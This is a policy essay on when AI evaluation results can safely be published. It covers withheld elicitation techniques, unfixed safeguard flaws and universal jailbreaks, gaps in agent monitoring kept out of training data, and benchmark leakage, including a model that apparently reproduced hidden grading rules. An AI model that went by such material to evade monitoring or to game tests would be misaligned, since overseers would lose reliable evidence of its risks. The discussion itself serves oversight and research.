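It is harder to decide whether to publish techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. Readers need to know how hard the testers tried, but an attacker could copy their methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, even though developers have a common interest in other testing research.

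An embargo would do little to reduce these risks beyond postponing the harm, though it solves most of a journal's problem. Facts about a pathogen can stay useful for decades, and a prompting technique works as long as people can use a model that responds to it. Cyberattack methods may lose their value sooner, once defenders have fixed the software flaws these methods exploit.

Researchers often avoid the problem by testing something harmless instead. They might measure how much a model helps people make a medicine or grow low-risk bacteria, then infer how much it would help with a weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that they do this partly because carrying out or publishing a study of AI help with weapons could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Developers can publish results from harmless tests much more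 freely, but those results are less direct evidence of the danger. A law that required developers to publish every report in full, without exceptions, could conflict with these other laws and force a developer to break one or the other.

### Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet

A report can also describe a flaw in a model's safeguards that readers could exploit until the developer fixes it. Software security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, usually by telling the vendor privately and setting a date for making the flaw public. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that handles such reports, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not the vendor has a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team publishes 30 days after the fix so that users have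 time to install it.

The deadline protects users from a vendor that would rather ignore the flaw. In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires, within about a week of reporting the flaw. The technical details stay private until later, much like the closed papers in Harnad's repository.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from August 2026, adapts this practice to AI by separating security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be clearly undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help in causing harm soon, and have a specific, feasible fix. A few severe safeguard failures are included, such as a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards on many subjects. Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally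 makes the vulnerability public within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix it.

When a model has a behavioural flaw, such as flattering users, deceiving them or harming their mental health, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer would probably make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. A parent choosing a chatbot benefits from knowing that it encourages delusions, while an attacker learns almost nothing from this. Many behavioural flaws are unsolved scientific problems, so a 60-day delay would just leave customers uninformed.

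The policy has an exception for evaluators' contracts. To get special access to a model, Transluce may have to sign a confidentiality agreement that prevents it from following its own deadlines. In that case, it promises to keep to the spirit of those deadlines where it can.

Describing a flaw is usually much less dangerous once the developer has fixed it. But developers can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and Transluce may withhold details indefinitely if patching a flaw isn't feasible.

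Some weaknesses are in the systems that monitor a model. Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 risk report that its monitoring of AI agents has gaps, but it describes some of them only in the unredacted version, to keep those descriptions out of search indexes and training data. A future model trained on them might learn how to evade monitoring.

### Test questions that leak

Benchmark contamination is another reason not to publish test questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new tests to repositories, forums and other datasets, so a developer may train on a test without intending to. This can go unnoticed when the developer does not disclose the model's training data.

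*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model was given a few solved examples and one test question, then allowed to keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, along with their official answers. Across repeated runs, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known coding test, and copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek's V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

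The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 tests, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This method is deliberately harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. The new ranking therefore doesn't prove that ERNIE is the weakest model, but it shows how much of its lead depended on leaked questions.

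A developer can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions, for example by writing many similar ones and training on those. MaxxBench, another team's test, checks for this by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar coding tasks. When the November researchers ran it on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, the success rate was 68%, compared with 84% on the original tasks. Some of the new versions may have been harder, but a model with general skill should show a smaller drop.

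The same model also seemed to draw on grading rules it had never received. One task asked for a piece of music in four parts, and when the researchers had the model list its instructions, it included the exact vocal ranges a hidden test would check. Standard vocal ranges are fairly easy to guess, so this example is not conclusive. But an automated judge found possible hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

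Leakage may matter less for comparing models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that leaked tests raised most scores by similar amounts, so the rankings rarely changed. This is not very reassuring for safety decisions, which often depend on whether a model's score passes a fixed threshold.

All 20 tests in the November study measure general knowledge and skill. In safety tests, the effect of memorisation depends on what a high score means. If a model has memorised a biology exam, it may look more dangerous than it is. If it has memorised the attacks in a safeguard test, it may look safer than it is, because it can refuse those attacks and still fail against a new one. The second error is worse for the public, and developers have more reason to let it happen. Testers should be especially careful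 with questions about safeguards.

Evaluators already have ways to protect their tests. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it shares. It also adds canary strings, distinctive text that makes leaked copies easier to find. It reports only overall scores so that developers can't tune their models to particular tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, launched a programme in 2026 that tests volunteers' models on data the developers haven't seen, starting with image analysis.

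These precautions conflict with the usual idea of transparency. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company credit for releasing the prompts behind its risk tests, and outsiders need those prompts to repeat the tests. But once released, the prompts may end up in the next model's training data. Unlike an unfixed flaw, a published test becomes a bigger problem as copies spread. The problem ends when evaluators retire the test, and they can then usually publish the questions unless the content is itself dangerous.

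### Publishing the result without the recipe

The three risks affect different parts of a report:

| Part of the report | Main risk of publishing it | When the risk fades |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that a model crossed a danger threshold | Attracts attackers to the model | When the model is no longer available |
| Hazardous questions and answers | Teach an attacker | Slowly, if at all |
| Technique for drawing out dangerous abilities | An attacker can copy it | When no available model responds to it |
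| Specific flaw in a safeguard | An attacker can exploit it | After a fix, but not for downloaded copies |
| Harmless test questions | Future models may memorise them | When evaluators retire the test |
| Overall score | Little | Rarely needs a delay |

A developer could say that its model gives beginners substantial help with biological weapons and withhold the protocol that showed this. An attacker might choose that model because of the statement, but wouldn't learn from it what to ask. Customers, governments and the developer's critics can act on it. It is also far more useful than a notice that somebody ran a test. As Charnock and colleagues point out, outsiders can't tell from such a notice what the evaluators found or whether the developer dealt with it.

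The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, makes a similar distinction in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). It recommends publishing the research question, general methods, headline findings and limitations, with one sample question edited to remove anything dangerous. Detailed methods would go only to trusted researchers, agencies and other developers. Specific weaknesses would stay private until the developer fixes them or a set period passes, perhaps 12 months. Many of the forum's experts also wanted to publish the techniques used to draw out a model's abilities, but others disagreed. As a compromise, the forum suggests reporting how many hours the testers spent.

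The forum would let evaluators disclose less when the result is worse. If a model crosses a danger threshold, they may publish little more than its overall risk level. The forum says they should not name a model whose weakness could significantly increase biological risk, although elsewhere it recommends naming models that are already publicly available. Saying more about safer models is sensible, because describing a model that can't help an attacker is mostly harmless. But the public would learn least about the most dangerous models, and a developer that controlled the decision could hide the results that mattered most.

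Government institutes have also not settled what evaluators should and should not share. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed this as an open question for an international network of such institutes. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute favours openness by default, but would withhold dangerous datasets, insights from attacks on models, and part of any test that could leak. Developers would receive full details of their models' vulnerabilities, trusted bodies some sensitive material, and the public enough to understand the result.

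The Canadian institute says evaluators still disagree about how much of a test to keep private. It thinks keeping a small portion private won't reduce the risk much, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. The network's guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce leakage, but it does not cover safeguard testing, where publication is most likely to help an attacker.

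### The dispute over the bird flu papers

This problem arose in open science in 2011, when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent its to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed about 59% of those known to have caught it.

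The US government asked an advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review both papers. In December the board recommended publishing the main conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reported that the journals could refuse this request. The editor of *Science* said his response would depend heavily on a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them. Paul Keim, the board's chair, accepted that the details would eventually get out but wanted to give vaccine and drug developers a head start.

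By March 2012 the government had still not found a secure way to share the details. The board then reviewed revised versions of both papers, met the researchers and received a classified security briefing. One author had clarified that the altered virus spread through the air but killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific revisions.

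The majority thought neither paper would enable misuse in the near term, and that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous mutations in the wild. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and that existing surveillance was too poor to benefit from it soon. In April the US health secretary and the NIH director agreed that both papers should be published in full, according to The Scientist. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

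This decided what happened to two papers but did not produce a general rule. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (November 2012) described such decisions as "informed but subjective judgments". It suggested basing any restriction or delay on how much harm the research could do, how soon, whether countermeasures existed, and how easily somebody could misuse the information. A delay might last until a countermeasure was widely available. Neither of NSABB's 2012 reports solved the problem of controlled access.

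NIH had funded the research, and its public access policy already required authors to deposit their accepted manuscripts. That policy could not have settled the H5N1 dispute, because open-access rules determine who can read a manuscript and the dispute was about what the manuscripts should contain. If the journals had accepted shortened papers, the authors would have deposited those.

The board also said that researchers and funders should identify such risks before anyone writes a paper. AI evaluators could do this fairly easily because they usually know before a test begins whether it concerns biological weapons. They could agree in advance which parts to publish, so that a developer couldn't wait for the result before deciding how dangerous publication would be.

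### Security as an excuse

A developer with a bad result has an obvious reason to call it too dangerous to publish. Readers can't check that claim without seeing the withheld passage, and few people want to argue for publishing something that might help a terrorist.

The word "security" can also cover a company's own interests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access, including both leaks that could help an attacker and damage to a developer's reputation if worrying behaviour became public. Reputational damage is a real harm to the company, but it doesn't justify keeping the behaviour from people who use the model.

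One way to test a security claim is to ask what an attacker could do with the passage in question. In the agent monitor example, this test would keep the sampling rate private but not the number of misses, and trade secret law would probably make the same distinction.

Someone outside the company still has to read the redacted passage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the public version of the report with the full one. Anthropic had made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR considered whether each reason was fair, whether secrecy was worth the loss to the public, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found all five redactions broadly reasonable, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. It also found that one of the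 four passages redacted to protect intellectual property contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property.

This is good evidence that a reviewer can check redactions without revealing them. But it is only one report, from a company that volunteered for the review, and METR had no power to restore redacted text. METR also did not assess whether Anthropic should have included other information that it had shared privately.

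SecureBio gives the evaluator more control. It withholds biological material that appears on a reference list of hazardous content, or that academics, civil society groups or governments advise it to withhold. Developers can't remove a result for being unfavourable, and SecureBio says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

A reviewer may still be too cautious, since people are more likely to blame them for a published recipe than for an unnecessary redaction. Security clearance would let a reviewer see the evidence and catch a developer that lied about it, but it wouldn't settle every honest disagreement. The H5N1 board members had read the same papers, and a third still opposed publishing Fouchier's data.

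## Designing a deposit rule for AI evaluation results

Honest reviewers will sometimes disagree about what is safe to publish, so a deposit rule has to specify who decides, how long they may take, and what the public can read in the meantime. It also has to specify what the record must contain.

The rule below would apply to developers large enough to fall under SB 53's main duties. It would cover tests for serious dangers, such as a model helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or escaping human control. Most of the rule's parts already exist elsewhere. The time limits are judgement calls, and legislators could change any of them without damaging the rest of the rule.

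| Part of the rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Registration | Before a programme of tests starts, the developer files the question, the model version, the planned tests and the result that would change its conclusion |
| Trigger | The developer releases the model or lets staff beyond the teams that build and test it use it, whichever comes first |
| Deadline | The regulator gets the full record by release, or within 30 days of wider internal use if that is earlier. The public version opens on release, or after six months of internal use if the model is still unreleased |
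| Record | A fixed set of fields, plus any explanation the developer wants to add |
| Access | The public, vetted researchers and the regulator see different amounts |
| Redaction log | Every removal has a reason, a length, an end or review date, and a note on whether a conclusion depends on it |
| Disputes | An independent reviewer decides within 21 days |
| Sanction | The developer can't release the model until the record is complete, and pays a daily fine if a record on internal use is late |

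### When the developer has to deposit

A model's release is a convenient trigger for deposit because it is easy to observe, but it can come late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

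The rule therefore also covers internal use, but allows more time for the public version because a model's abilities are a valuable secret until release. The six-month limit stops a company from keeping those abilities secret indefinitely by never releasing the model.

Some later events should require an updated record. Charnock and colleagues list the main candidates, including a large gain in ability, new tools, changes to monitoring or permissions, and a serious incident. Outsiders can't see most of these events, so the regulator would depend on the developer to report them honestly.

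The best alternative to a release-day deadline is a fixed schedule, such as a report every quarter. Staff preparing a launch are in a hurry and may be careless with a record due that day. A quarterly report would also cover internal models without requiring a definition of "use". But a developer that launched a model the day after filing could sell it for three months before the public saw any results. A reasonable compromise is to require the fixed fields by release and allow another 90 days for longer analysis.

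### What the record contains

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's minimum list, published on the website of ISED, is a good starting point because it suits almost any test. Evaluators should report the following:

- what the test is for and which situations it applies to
- the method
- the model and its settings
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

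Uncertainty can change how a reader should interpret a score. In the institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly would be expected to score between 74% and 89% on similar questions. A competing model that answers 87 correctly might be no better. If the developer had set its danger threshold at 85%, a score of 83% would be weak evidence that the model was below it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers report more detail, including which score would rule a danger in or out, whether they chose that score before running the test, and how long they had to interpret the results before launch. They should also report any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

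In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against this standard, which came out after the reports did. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly or fully met by at least one report, and the other seven by none. All three reports lacked sample questions, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, and a statement of what specific result would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so other reports probably had larger gaps.

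One of the three shows how much a test's format can affect the results. In OpenAI's report, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, a gap the first format hadn't shown. OpenAI had named the format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so there is no sign that anyone hid anything. But a field for explaining how a different format might change the score would have helped readers.

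A repository wouldn't need to invent its own file format. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public system that collects test results from many sources in one structure. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard tests) and 101,843 results. Users can trace each score to the exact subset of questions and scoring rule behind it, so they don't confuse different tests that share a name. The system also flags missing information, and has one view for researchers and a plainer one for policymakers.

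The flags show which fields people leave empty when reporting is voluntary:

| What is missing | How often |
|---|---|
| At least one basic setting needed to rerun the test | 96.5% of distinct scores |
| The test plan and limits, in tests of AI agents | 100% of distinct scores |
| A link to a plan registered before the test | 100% of benchmarks |
| Results from a second party | 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark |

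In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers had filled in none. Developers know the settings they used, so they could fill in a compulsory field with very little effort. The figures may exaggerate the problem somewhat, since a detail could appear in a long system card that the system didn't read. Most of the results also seem to come from general ability tests rather than safety tests.

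Outside testers should be able to attach their own results to a developer's record. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of those differences may be due to chance, but a reader with only one score wouldn't know that the results differed.

Legislators could require a detailed report instead of a form and let the developer decide how to write it. The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid formats may encourage gaming or limit innovation. Evaluators have also been slow to adopt long forms, which is why Evaluation Cards fills in most fields automatically from existing data. A form also can't guarantee a good test, since a developer could meet every STREAM criterion while describing a bad one. The deposit rule therefore standardises only the facts that every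 reader needs, and software could take many of them directly from the test logs.

### Who can read what

The regulator would receive everything, including hazardous test questions. In STREAM's voluntary version of this, a developer that leaves a dangerous detail out of its public report gives it to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then provides a statement for the report. Readers then know that someone outside the company has seen the detail.

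Vetted researchers would see some of what the public can't, such as full test methods and techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar middle tier for biological tests. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants also favoured giving trusted technical bodies more detail than the public. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to share than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive and apply to fewer situations.

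Without this group, only the regulator could read the method, so nobody else could properly challenge the regulator's interpretation. That is a reason to include the group, although there is a good case for leaving it out. A rule with only two levels of access would be simpler, vetting tends to favour people with the right connections, and the bird flu dispute showed how hard controlled access is to set up. Government institutes might be able to do the vetting together, since UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network that already links institutes from ten members. The public record should contain enough to be useful even if this arrangement fails.

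### A log of every redaction

In its report on four companies, METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this judgment was subjective, and that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report. Under the deposit rule, the log would list every removal so readers could judge the pattern.

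STREAM has a useful model for the entries. Its sample question about modifying a pathogen omits the dangerous words, but labels give the type and rough length of the missing material, such as four protocol steps of about 600 words. Readers can tell how difficult the question is without seeing the answer.

The end date should depend on the reason for the redaction. If the danger may never fade, as with knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, the reviewer would re-examine the redaction every year.

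An outside evaluator could instead issue a single statement on whether the redactions affect the conclusions. This would take less work than the log and be less likely to reveal something by accident, and METR has found some redactions hard to describe safely. For those redactions, the log could allow a vague entry if the reviewer agrees that a clearer one would be dangerous. California's redaction rule has no such check.

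### Who settles disputes, and what happens to latecomers

Neither the developer nor the evaluator should choose the reviewer. A regulator could appoint a small panel, pay it from a fee on all large developers, and bar members from working for those developers for a period before and after they serve. If the panel missed its 21-day deadline, passages redacted for security would stay redacted, while those the developer claimed as trade secrets would become public after another 30 days, giving the developer time to go to court.

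A backlog that keeps everything closed, like Oregon's, gives developers a reason to make as many claims as possible. Opening a trade secret because a panel was slow may seem harsh, but developers would know the deadline in advance, as Monsanto knew EPA's terms after 1978.

Alternatively, the regulator's own staff could decide, as they do for food studies in the European Union. They would have clearer legal authority than a separate panel, and the same people could learn from every case. A separate panel is harder for one political appointee to influence and has less reason to protect the regulator's earlier decisions, but people who are both qualified and independent would be hard to find.

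The main sanction would work like the completeness check for European food studies. The developer couldn't release a model until every registered test had a result and every redaction had a stated reason. A passage awaiting a decision wouldn't delay the release.

A large fine would be easier to pass into law than a power to delay releases, and it would also be effective against a company that had already released a model. But it would have to be far larger than California's to matter to the biggest developers. The rule needs fines anyway for models that a company uses only internally, because they have no release to delay.

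### A fictional evaluation

Suppose a company called Larkfield wants to know whether its new model, Heron 3, could give a novice expert-level help with virology laboratory problems. Larkfield writes 120 questions, and human experts answer 40% of them correctly on average. On 2 March 2028, it registers a plan to test the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and with safeguards while testers attack them. It states that a score below 40% would count as evidence against expert-level help.

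Larkfield gives its other staff access to Heron 3 on 20 April and files the full record on 15 May, five days before the deadline. It asks to withhold the score from the attack, arguing that the number would encourage people to try the same thing. The evaluator, an outside nonprofit, disagrees, so the question goes to the panel. Heron 3 goes on sale on 1 June, when anyone can read this:

| Field | Public record on 1 June | What is withheld, why and until when |
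|---|---|---|
| Version | Heron 3, build of 10 April, no web access | Nothing |
| Purpose | To see whether a novice could get expert-level help with virology laboratory work | Detailed attack scenario, for security. Vetted researchers can read it. Review in June 2029 |
| Registration | 2 March, with three tests planned and three completed | Nothing |
| Questions | 120 written questions, with one edited example | The other questions and all answers, for security and to prevent leaks. No end date, with a yearly review |
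| Testers' effort | 300 hours of prompting and further training | The techniques, for security. Vetted researchers can read them. Review in June 2029 |
| Score without safeguards | 66 of 120, or 55% (likely range 46% to 64%) | Nothing |
| Score with safeguards | 6 of 120, or 5% (likely range 2% to 10%) | Nothing |
| Score under attack | Under review | The score, for security. Decision due by 5 June |
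| Attack method | Testers found one method that got past the safeguards | The method, for security. Vetted researchers get it 30 days after a fix, or on 31 July at the latest |
| Training data | Larkfield searched for the test questions and found none | The list of datasets, as a trade secret. Ends in June 2029 |
| Tester's interests | Larkfield wrote the questions and gave the evaluator free access. A foundation paid for the work | Nothing |
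| Conclusion | Larkfield considers the release safe because the score stays below 40% even under attack | This conclusion depends on the withheld score |

A short summary of the kind California accepts could have given readers the same conclusion, but readers can also see from the record that a key piece of evidence for that conclusion is missing.

On 5 June the panel orders Larkfield to publish the missing score, because the record already shows that an attack works and the score wouldn't help anyone carry it out. Heron 3 answered 42 of 120 questions, or 35%, which is below the threshold, as Larkfield said. But the likely range is 27% to 44%, so the test can't rule out that the model matches the average expert once somebody gets past its safeguards. Customers and critics can now ask Larkfield why it was so confident. If Larkfield fixes the flaw and repeats the test, the new result will appear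 next to the old one, under the same permanent number.

### Would developers test less?

A developer that must publish bad results may decide not to look for them. An argument from economics suggests that compulsory publication might not be necessary. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news.

Suppose four companies have safety scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20, and customers know that each has tested its product. If nobody publishes, customers assume each company has the average score, which is 50. The companies with 80 and 60 therefore benefit from publishing. The average of the remaining two is 30, so the company with 40 publishes as well. Only the company with 20 doesn't publish, and customers can infer that its score is low. Economists call this unravelling.

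Voluntary disclosure is often incomplete in practice. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how customers choose AI systems when they know less than the sellers, cites research on food labels which found that companies with healthy products volunteered nutritional details, while companies with unhealthy ones often didn't. Compulsory labels made the unfavorable figures visible.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, identify a reason that applies particularly well to AI: a silent company may not have tested at all. If the example also included four companies that hadn't tested their products and would score 50 on average, the companies with 80 and 60 would still publish. The other six would then average about 43, so the company with 40 would be better off saying nothing, because customers couldn't distinguish it from the companies that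 don't know their own scores. Customers of AI developers are in much the same position.

The same two economists show why compulsory publication can reduce testing. Suppose a test costs a developer $4 million and is equally likely to produce a good or a bad result. Publishing a good result raises profit by $10 million, and publishing a bad one lowers it by $10 million. If the developer may hide a bad result and nobody penalises silence, it gains $10 million half the time and nothing otherwise. Its average gain is $5 million, or $1 million after the cost of the test, so testing is worthwhile. If it must publish every result, the gains and losses cancel out on average and it loses the $4 million it spent, so it does better by not testing and the public learns nothing.

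This example is harsher than their model, in which a company always gets some value from a test because it can set a better price once it knows the risk. But the test is worth less when the company can't hide bad news, so fewer companies pay for it. They conclude that either rule can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure can be better because companies run more tests, and customers hear about more products that turn out to be safe.

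That advantage matters less for the dangers this rule covers. Polinsky and Shavell studied products that might harm their buyers, who benefit from learning that a product is safer than expected. When a model might help somebody start an epidemic, the bad results matter most to everyone else, and voluntary disclosure keeps those results hidden.

They also find that the choice between the two rules makes no difference if a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless. Buyers then don't need to worry about the risk, and the company has a reason to measure it. But no developer could pay for a catastrophe with millions of victims, so liability can't replace disclosure for AI.

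A bad result may also cost less than 10 if the developer gets it early enough to fix the problem. Suppose a repair costs 5 and customers then value the model as highly as one that passed the first time. The developer gains 10 half the time and 5 the other half, which leaves an average of 3.5 after paying for the test. It would now test even though it had to publish both the failure and the repair. This is a good reason to require registration while the developer can still change the model.

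### Requiring the test and registering it first

If a developer can't release a model without testing it, it can no longer avoid bad news by staying ignorant. Registration has a different effect, because it lets customers see who has tested. Suppose that customers are wary of an unregistered model and that this costs its developer 6:

| Rule | Average result of testing | Result of not testing | What the developer does |
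|---|---|---|---|
| It may hide bad results, and silence costs nothing | +1 | 0 | Tests, and publishes only good results |
| It must publish every result | -4 | 0 | Doesn't test |
| It must publish every result, and customers avoid unregistered models | -4 | -6 | Tests, and publishes every result |
| It must test and publish before release | -4 | It can't sell the model | Tests if the model is worth releasing, and publishes every result |

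The third row works only if customers check the register and care about what they find. The fourth doesn't depend on customers doing either, so a deposit rule should include a duty to test. Polinsky and Shavell themselves say that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate what companies find out.

Governments regulate the rigor of testing rather imperfectly. The two economists note that American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. A developer that had to run "a biological weapons test" could choose an easy one. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns that companies may have reason to design evaluations that aren't rigorous enough, to make their systems less likely to fail. The regulator would need to set a minimum level of effort for each danger and raise it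 as testing methods improved.

Registration also prevents a developer from repeating a test until it gets the result it wants. If a borderline model passes half the time by chance, it has a seven-in-eight probability of passing at least once in three attempts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a team runs three studies and publishes only the one with a positive result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. The deposit form should include the same question.

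*Reproducibility* (2025) supports compulsory preregistration in AI research but acknowledges that researchers find it can cause stress and lengthen projects. Safety testers also need to follow up surprises they couldn't have planned for. The rule could let them explore freely, as long as they labelled the results as exploratory and didn't use them to justify a release. They would still have to tell the regulator promptly about any sign of serious danger, so that they couldn't delay reporting bad news by labelling it exploratory.

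A developer might secretly run a test first and register it only after passing. This is a serious problem because AI tests are often cheap to repeat. Firms that supply test questions could report which developers had used the questions, much as European laboratories must report the food studies that companies order from them. The regulator could also inspect computer logs and protect employees who report hidden tests. These checks wouldn't catch every case, but a secret test would involve several people and risk exposure.

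Participants in the workshop on risk modelling suggested legal protection for developers that disclose problems early. This could make developers more willing to test their models and publish bad results. But broad immunity would leave injured people without compensation and weaken the developer's reason to fix the model. A narrower protection might reduce the penalty for a breach that the developer reported promptly, while still allowing injured people to sue.

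### Public evidence or confidential audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose relying much more on independent expert auditors, who would get deep access to a company's models, records and staff. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would read the complete findings, while the public could get a summary or a redacted version. They propose this because they think many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

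An auditor can find things that a deposit rule would miss, because a deposit form covers only what its designers thought of. An auditor can follow up an odd remark in an interview or notice that a safety team has no power to stop a launch. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state how much confidence readers should have in an audit, on a four-level scale. The first level matches the best current practice. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Brundage and colleagues would also have an audit's findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and a repository could adopt the same rule.

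Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims. Most of these claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

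She expects three benefits. Developers could learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to try it themselves, which is difficult for competitors to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company staff from moving quickly, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, since a weak investigation is hard to recognise when only its conclusion is public.

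METR's own account supports the last point. In the four-company report, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with them, and it stands by its conclusions. These decisions may have been sensible, but a reader who sees only an auditor's verdict cannot tell whether the auditor made similar or worse ones.

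Developers' strongest objection stems from the first benefit Cotra lists, because details that help a competitor copy a monitoring system may also help it copy other things. METR's November assessment showed how much a company may remove when the subject is its own AI research. Evidence of that kind will probably stay confidential for some time, and an audit is much better than nothing. Even Cotra accepts that perfect openness isn't possible. METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code.

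Her argument is more convincing for models on sale, where developers have weaker claims to secrecy. Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditors also need checking, and propose a body that could withdraw their accreditation. That body's job would be easier if outside scientists could read the evidence and report bad audits.

A deposit rule can use auditors without letting audits replace the public record. Auditors could compare the register with the developer's computer logs to find unregistered tests, and confirm that each withheld passage matches its description in the redaction log. Their report would go into the repository under the same redaction rules as other reports.
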